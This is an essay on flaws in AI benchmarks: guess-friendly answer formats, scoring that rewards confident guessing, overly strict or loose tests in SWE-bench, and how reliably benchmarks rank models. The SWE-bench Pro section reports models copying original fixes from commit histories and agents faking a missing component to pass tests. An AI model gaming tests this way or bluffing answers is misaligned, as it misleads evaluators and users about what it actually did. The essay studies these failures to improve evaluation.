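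Benchmark makers try to prevent such false acceptances by choosing answers that are hard to guess. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and its makers aimed for less than a 1% chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics. This works well against blind guessing but less well against a model that calculates small cases and infers the answer from a pattern without proving it, especially since FrontierMath lets models run programs.

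Whether that counts as cheating depends on the claim. An engineer who needs a number may not care how the model found it, as long as it is right, but a mathematician who needs a theorem does. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that numerical-answer problems and proof problems also favour different skills. Its author helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make them as creative as proof problems. In the AIME contest, the author writes, the main idea is usually obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is calculating correctly under time pressure. This is one person's experience, supported by similar reports from other problem setters, but it would help explain why models did well on such contests before they could write good proofs.

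The obvious remedy is to grade the whole proof. This takes experts a great deal of work if the proof is in ordinary language, as Epoch AI notes, so large benchmarks have mostly asked for final answers. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade attempts to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

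Models have solved two of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. In 2024, the best models got less than 2% of FrontierMath's final answers right, on problems whose solutions were known. The best models can therefore now produce valid arguments for their answers. But a benchmark that checks only final answers doesn't measure how a model reached them, so an individual score may still include correct answers without valid arguments.

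Checking proofs also removes the need for a reference answer, which unsolved problems don't have. The remaining risk is that someone translates a conjecture into Lean incorrectly, in which case a model can correctly prove the wrong thing. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Those have passed an initial review, but Epoch AI says they may still contain errors. Lean also can't help with questions about history or medicine, where the answer isn't a matter of proof.

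### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the date was in American order), 15 June and 1 January.

Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, guessing is the best strategy for a model that is unsure of the answer. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which is more than zero however small p is.

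Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the prompt, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

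For a threshold of t = 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper's figure of 2 is a slip, since that deduction corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. A model with 80% confidence in its answer can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. A model with 60% confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should answer "I don't know."

Grading against one reference answer can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets eight of them right.

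| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 60 | 68 |
| Deduct 1 point (t = 0.5) | 60 | 36 |
| Deduct 3 points (t = 0.75) | 60 | −28 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and HLE. Nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, *WildBench*, uses a model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response containing invented facts. They conclude that models keep hallucinating partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward hallucination.

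The mathematics shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but not how much developers' attention to benchmarks has changed what models do. Training provides some evidence, because developers often reward models using a similar right-or-wrong rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often make models' confidence less accurate and increase the number of wrong answers in other subjects. This makes it more plausible that benchmarks have changed models' behavior, although a training reward affects a model much more directly than a public leaderboard does.

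In Damani and colleagues' own method, which doesn't need a threshold, the model outputs a confidence q along with its answer. The reward includes a penalty equal to the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 80% confidence, the penalty is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The average penalty is smallest when q matches the model's true probability of being right. Training this way improved the models' accuracy as well as their confidence estimates.

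### Would penalties make better benchmarks?

Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers or have done so, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The main objection is that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film title and the right deduction depends on who is asking. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that a stated threshold is still fair because every model can adjust to it. If the threshold were unstated, a model would have to guess how cautious to be.

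They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date is not as bad as an entirely invented one, and a good response to an unclear question may be to ask what the person meant. The rule suits short factual questions better than most of what people ask chatbots.

A score that penalises wrong answers also combines two abilities, answering correctly and declining to answer when the answer would probably be wrong. This makes the score useful for judging whether people can trust a model's answers, but confusing as a measure of how many questions the model can answer correctly. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions separately would serve both purposes.

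Wrong reference answers cause a more serious difficulty, because a deduction magnifies their effect. A perfect model gets a share 1 − e of the marks and pays the deduction on the remaining e, so its average score is

(1 − e) − e × t/(1 − t) = 1 − e/(1 − t)

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% under ordinary scoring, 80% with a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, and 50% with t = 0.9. If 10% are wrong, it scores zero at t = 0.9, the same as a model that never answers. HLE's organisers found 18% disagreement in their subset. If 18% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would score −80% at t = 0.9. A benchmark therefore needs a very accurate answer key to use a high threshold.

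Epoch AI did not add penalties for wrong answers when it revised FrontierMath in June 2026. It still tells models in the prompt that a wrong answer and a missing one both score zero, so they lose nothing by guessing, though guesses rarely succeed on such problems.

HLE's organisers ask models how confident they are and publish a calibration error, which measures the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, but this doesn't affect the main score. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, while GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50%. These calibration errors are probably too high. A model that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong, and Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions or answers. The organisers also kept questions because leading models had failed them,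 and even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

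## Do software tests recognise correct programs?

Programming benchmarks run a model's code, so a correct program should pass however it is written. But the tests sometimes require details that weren't in the task description, and they sometimes miss bugs.

In SWE-bench, the tests that came with the original fix fail on the old code and must pass on the model's version. Older tests must also keep passing, to check that the edit hasn't broken something else. The developers wrote the new tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to allow for every other way to fix the problem.

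### Two error rates

Let p be the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct program. Let a be the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and b the share of wrong programs that they accept. Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With the right mix of errors, a worse model can come out ahead:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (p) | 90% | 70% |
| Correct programs rejected (a) | 20% | 5% |
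| Wrong programs accepted (b) | 10% | 30% |
| Observed pass rate | 73% | 75.5% |

Model A's score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, and Model B's is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3.

The same tests can have different error rates for two models, because the rates also depend on the programs each model writes. A model that names things as the original developers did will have fewer correct programs rejected. A model whose wrong programs handle the reported case and fail only on rare ones will have more of them accepted than a model whose wrong programs crash. If a and b were the same for both models, the better model would still score higher as long as a + b was below 1.

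### Correct fixes that fail

False rejections were one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't specify. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

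One task with tests that are too narrow comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's program for drawing class diagrams read the type hints in the code. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function, or without a helper, fails before the tests start.

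An example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. It missed the solution x = 0 when a was a multiple of p. The task describes only this bug, but the developers had fixed three issues in one change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed this bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

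The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that these tasks are a selected hard subset. Picking tasks that a model fails concentrates unfair tests, just as it concentrated wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. o3 passed those consistently, so their tests are possible to pass, but they may still reject some correct fixes.

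In 2025, Epoch AI called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", which was fair while models failed half the tasks. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and 82 faulty tasks could account for most of them.

### Remembered fixes

Some models passed tests that they had no fair way to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly request. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

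Memorising the original fix lowers *a* in the formula, because the model can reproduce details that the tests require. Two models that program equally well could then get different scores, with the higher score going to the one trained on more of Django's history.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorisation, with up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce at least part of an original fix or task description. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reproduced a comment from the Astropy code word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorised. The examples are good evidence that memorisation happened, but they don't show how much it raised the models' scores.

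Older benchmarks have the same problem. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study that compared models' performance on problems that closely resembled their training data with their performance on problems that didn't. The gap was between 32% and 62.5% on HumanEval and MBPP. Some of it may be because problems that appear all over the web are often easy.

### How can a model score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken?

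OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and people added requirements to each task description to make the tests fairer. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so both counts may be low.

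Yet the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the maximum score would be about 70%. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy rather than too hard. A model that solved every sound task would need to pass 28% of the broken ones to reach 80.3% by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers' count. More than half of these passes would come from tasks whose tests barely check the requested feature, which make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers' count.

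Some programs also pass strict tests because a model may guess the expected name or follow the same conventions as the original developers. Others pass because the model copied the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied the original fixes from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. The 80.3% is therefore quite possible, though nobody has published how much each cause contributed to it.

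Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not the label for each task, so outsiders can't check individual verdicts or recalculate scores on the sound tasks. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because developers promote their models with these scores and benefit if readers blame the remaining failures on the test. But the audits revealed that OpenAI's model had memorised solutions, and the company had to withdraw its own advice after the second audit. The better reason to believe the broad result is that researchers elsewhere have found much the same.

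### Measuring the gap between description and tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rated every task from 1 to 4 on whether the tests might fail a reasonable, correct fix written by a competent developer who had read only the description. A task counted as overspecified only if both models rated it at least 3.

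In one flagged task, a Django form field crashes when someone enters an enormous year. Stopping the crash is the only requirement in the description, but the tests also require the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

The two judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. Correcting the 23% for missed and wrongly flagged tasks hardly changes it, but those error rates come from clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones. The 35% is less certain because no SWE-bench Pro tasks were known to be fine.

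The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if the judges were flagging tasks that are hard for some other reason. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the original fix. They then regraded 2,186 patches (sets of edits to the code) that had failed only the tests added with the original fix, and 61% passed the loosened tests.

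Any weaker test passes more patches. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are surely wrong in the same way. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the second half of the study isn't a fully independent check on the first.

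Counting every patch that newly passes the loosened tests as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, with a median of 45, and would change the rank of 28 of them. But the largest gain exceeds the smallest by only 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, so the change could not reverse a lead larger than that.

### Adding the missing details

A benchmark maker can fix an overly strict test by loosening it or by adding the missing requirement to the task description. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, mostly added requirements. One task involves scanning the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test requires the name "Sample" for an application whose folder is called "Sample.app". The old description didn't mention removing the ".app" ending, and every system tested on that version failed. Once the description included this rule,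 all five systems tested solved the task.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and dropped 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of these tasks had faults in the grading software or its setup. In 141 tasks, the tests required something the description didn't state.

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. The new descriptions contain more information, and the tasks that were hardest to repair are gone, so this score does not establish that all the earlier failures were the benchmark's fault. Still, because the model failed only four tasks, it is unlikely that these projects contain many fair tasks that the best models cannot solve.

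Added details can also give away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares ways of choosing which details to reveal. Its own method, DefUse, reveals a name only if the original fix defines it and the new tests use it, or the reverse. `get_annotation` would qualify, but a helper function that no test uses would not. The hint gives the name, its location and, for a function, its inputs, but not what the function should do.

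On 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, this method revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for an imitation of SWE-bench Pro's own approach. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 of the tasks with the short hints and between 92 and 95 with longer ones, a difference that chance could easily produce in a single run. Most of the extra names were apparently unnecessary. Adding explanations of what the code should do raised scores further, but those explanations contained parts of the solution. For a task about language settings in the automation tool Ansible, the full hint was 13 times as long as the short one and named the command to run.

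### Faults in the grading software

Correct code can also fail when the tests are fine. The original grader for SWE-bench Pro could not install its hidden tests if the model had edited one of the same data files, even when a correct fix required that edit. Two models failed 44 runs for this reason. For other tasks, the grader ran every test in a large project, which could exhaust the computer's memory.

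Scores also depend on the hardware used to run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Many developers would present a 6-point lead as a real improvement.

### Wrong fixes that pass

The opposite error, passing an incorrect program, has a longer history. HumanEval's few tests per problem can miss many bugs. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number gives the right answer for 3, 7, 5, but for 7, 7, 5 it returns 7 instead of 5. The program passes if no test repeats the largest number.

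*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how EvalPlus, released in 2023, adds many more tests to HumanEval. A model writes extra inputs, and a program alters these to produce many others. Written conditions then remove invalid inputs, such as a list with only one distinct number. A trusted solution supplies the expected output for the rest. The new tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the old ones. The method depends on the trusted solution being right and on each input having only one acceptable output.

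Large projects are harder to test this way, because a fix may affect many parts of the program and the description often leaves some behaviour unspecified. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first added tests for code that the existing tests never ran. A model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and the system wrote tests to catch them. The SWE-ABS tests lowered the scores of the top five agents by 14.56 points on average, compared with 0.70 for UTBoost.

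The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. *SWE-ABS* describes all the rejected patches as incorrect, which assumes that the new tests are fair, and they may not always be. Tests that developers wrote by hand and OpenAI's reviewers then screened were too strict in perhaps a fifth of tasks, and there is no obvious reason why machine-written tests would avoid this problem.

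This doubt is greater for *SWE-Proof* (2026), which reports that 26.8% of passing patches failed a further audit. The audit looked for differences between the patch and the original fix, but a patch can behave differently and still be right, like the Django fix that returns what the user typed. The 26.8% therefore probably includes some acceptable alternatives as well as wrong patches.

A submission can also pass the tests without solving the task. To test the old SWE-bench Pro grader, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that left the project's code alone and replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED". It received full marks. Real agents did something similar by faking a software component they couldn't download. The revised benchmark prevents both tricks by copying only the model's edits into a clean environment and running the tests there.

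### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR compared the tests with the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged them all, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

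Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores fell by about 24 points on average, with a standard error of 2.7.

Only some of that half of the passing patches were false acceptances, in that they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or didn't match the project's style. Whether these should count as failures depends on the claim being made. A company that wants to keep the code for years should care about style, but someone who just needs the crash to stop may not.

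METR also had maintainers review 31 patches from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. This seems to conflict with the evidence of widespread false rejection, but the sample is so small that the true share of tasks with a false rejection could be as high as 18%. The patches also came from older models, and weaker models write more patches that are actually wrong. The maintainers' standard was also stricter, so rejecting a patch that worked but was badly written could still count as fair.

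### Which error is larger?

A rough calculation can combine the two kinds of error for the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Together they have 11,041 passing patches, an average of about 368 of 500 tasks per submission. The tests from *SWE-ABS* would remove 73 of those 368, and the loosened tests from Aggarwal and Hu would add about 45 others.

| Which corrections are right? | Tasks solved | Share of 500 |
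|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger tests | 295 | 59% |
| Both | 340 | 68% |
| Neither | 368 | 74% |
| Only the loosened tests | 413 | 83% |

Both corrections are probably too large, because stronger tests can reject good patches and looser tests can accept bad ones. The two studies may also have used slightly different lists of submissions. Even so, the range from 59% to 83% is a fair indication of how imprecisely a score of 74% measures the number of correct fixes.

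If both corrections are right, the tests reject 45 of 340 correct programs (a = 13%) and accept 73 of 160 wrong ones (b = 46%). If p is the share of tasks a model solves, the two errors cancel when pa = (1 − p)b, which gives p = b/(a + b), or about 78%. The benchmark would overstate the score of a model that solves fewer than 78% of the tasks and understate the score of one that solves more. A perfect model would score 87%, because the tests would reject 13% of its correct programs.

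## Can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

A benchmark can score every model too low and still put them in the right order. It ranks two models correctly as long as its errors for them differ by less than the true gap between them. If Model A can do 80% of some kind of task and Model B can do 70%, a test that scores A 15 points too low and B 10 points too low still puts A ahead, by 65% to 60%.

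This is the strongest defence of imperfect benchmarks, and the best evidence for it comes from image recognition.

### The ImageNet replication

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They tested more than 60 models on 10,000 of the new images, and accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set.

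| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the change well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The line slopes upwards, so models with higher original scores usually have higher new scores too. The few rank changes were mostly small, and those at the top involved models that were nearly tied.

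Chance can't explain the drop, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of only about one point. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation. Years of tuning models on the same test images should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning, but the better models lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

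A small difference in how people selected photographs therefore changed scores substantially. The best model fell from 96% to 90% on a more lenient measure, which gives credit if the right label is among a model's five best guesses. Recht and colleagues equate that drop to about five years of progress.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they skew comparisons between models and people. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

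In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the useful scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because rankings, unlike scores, replicate. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. The main models of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

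Every model in that experiment learned from the same data. Hardt argues that rankings of language models are less trustworthy partly because these models learn from different data. A developer may have trained a model on many examples that resemble the test, so a worse model can win because it "simply crammed better for the test".

He also worries about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose Model A beats Model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. If we add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to tasks where scores vary widely.

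Hardt's remaining concern is that models are overtaking the people who grade them. Using models as graders introduces bias, and correcting that bias still takes many human judgements. He writes that when the tested model is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction reduces the number of human judgements needed by no more than half.

### Giving every model the same practice

Training every model on the same practice questions before the test may correct for unequal preparation. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) tried this with 53 models. Among models trained with equal computing power, newer ones led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. Once every model had the same practice, the lead disappeared. Much of the apparent progress on these two tests had therefore come from better preparation.

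In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) asked whether benchmarks would rank models more similarly if every model had equal practice before the test. They tested 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, each with at least 1,000 training questions.

1. They ranked the models on each benchmark as released.
2. They trained a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's practice questions, which gave them 1,464 trained models.
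3. They ranked the trained copies on each benchmark's test questions.
4. They compared the rankings for every pair of benchmarks, before and after practice.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmarks compared | τ as released | τ after practice |
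|---|---|---|
| All pairs, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open with all others, average | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 24% of model pairs in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.76 means that they do so for 12%. Practice therefore halved the disagreement, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The large change for NQ-Open makes sense, since InstructGPT had earlier learned from a few examples to give the short answers that score well under exact match there.

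The order of the models after practice probably reflects something they already had, rather than an artificial effect of the training. For models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), the researchers ranked how well each predicted ordinary text before any practice, and that ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice (τ = 0.78).

The experiment covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the largest is 200 times the size of the smallest. Good agreement is easier to get across such a range than among nearly equal models. The method is also hard to apply to the models most people care about, because many benchmarks come without practice questions and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026)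 avoids the need for practice questions by using a form of reinforcement learning that requires no training data. This approach also brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, closer together.

Equal practice also changes what scores measure. They show which model has the most potential after further training, which helps a company that plans to adapt one. A company that will use the model as released should care about its present performance, including whatever its developer trained into it. Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept this in the published version of their paper and recommend practice as a complement to ordinary testing.

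### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even without practice on them. Epoch AI compared the rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Psychologists have studied this kind of pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying quantity, "general intelligence", to account for it. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce the observed correlations. With one factor, the model for a score is

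score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's level on the shared factor, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including special skills and luck. If the scores and the factor are standardized, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of each loading is the share of the variance in that benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the first benchmark and 64% for the second.

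Several studies using this method, or the closely related principal component analysis, have found one dominant factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In the practice experiment, the factor accounted for 70% of the variance among the 61 models as released and 86% after practice. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

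The share was lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, whose benchmarks also covered video, games and computer use. A smaller second component, barely distinguishable from noise, was associated with doing well on agent tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title.

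An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It warned that the result of any factor analysis depends on which tasks are included.

The main reply to the charge of narrow coverage is that a single factor may account for most differences between models. If it does, a test made up mostly of code will still put them in roughly the right order for writing and advice, and testing everything would be wasteful. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' results and a few of each new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score and 2.6 with ten, but the second figure understates the error on unknown scores because it counts the ten known scores as predictions with no error. An error of 9 points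 is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but far too large to separate close rivals.

### Does the order hold among the best models?

A correlation across all models can be much weaker among the top models. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Among children in the same school year, the correlation almost disappears. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, because some of its benchmarks include models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

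The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let r be the correlation between two benchmarks across all models, and let k be the spread of the leaders' scores on the first benchmark as a fraction of the spread for all models. If the relation between the benchmarks is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation among the leaders is

kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 0.2, it drops to 0.38.

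*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected published scores for 34 models and found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. The top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, but their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points. The overall trend would predict a gap of only 0.7 points. Someone who picked the top coding model could therefore end up with a noticeably weaker model for science, even though a wrong pick would matter little for coding.

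The order of the top models can be uncertain even on a single benchmark. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups models whose ranks the data cannot separate. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading group contains 24 models at the 95% level and still has 13 at the looser 80% level. Other benchmarks separate their leaders better. On LiveBench, the leading group contains only one model at the 95% level.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, adjusted the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard for influences such as who had submitted each model and how that person had tuned it. The adjusted order was similar to the original (a rank correlation of 0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The adjusted ranking isn't fully accurate either, because some contributors may build better models, and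 the adjustment would remove part of that advantage. Still, a place in the top tenth is much more reliable than a place in the top 1%.

Rankings can also carry over to real events. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, though excluding two changes at American banks lowered this to 0.73. The same five models led both lists, but Claude Sonnet fell from second to fifth because the models in the middle of the real-world ranking were nearly tied.

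Answer matching and the looser tests for SWE-bench Verified also changed some models' ranks, but the looser tests could not reverse a large lead. Flawed tests often misrank models whose scores are close, but usually not those whose scores are far apart.

### What is the shared factor?

The dominant factor may mostly measure model size. In the practice experiment, it rose with the computing power used to train each model. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that the factors found in earlier analyses largely reflected size, and proposes a "structured capabilities" model that separates size from ability.

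The rankings may still be right, since a larger model may be better at nearly everything. But when models are similar in size, agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence that a narrow benchmark ranks them correctly, because the agreement came from differences in size.

Time has a similar effect. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and recent ones good at everything, which makes all benchmarks look related. Within shorter periods, the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% for models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release specialised reasoning models. The fall may be real, but the later group has only four models, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance and would usually explain much more even if the scores were random.

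Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Both worlds would produce similar tables of scores.

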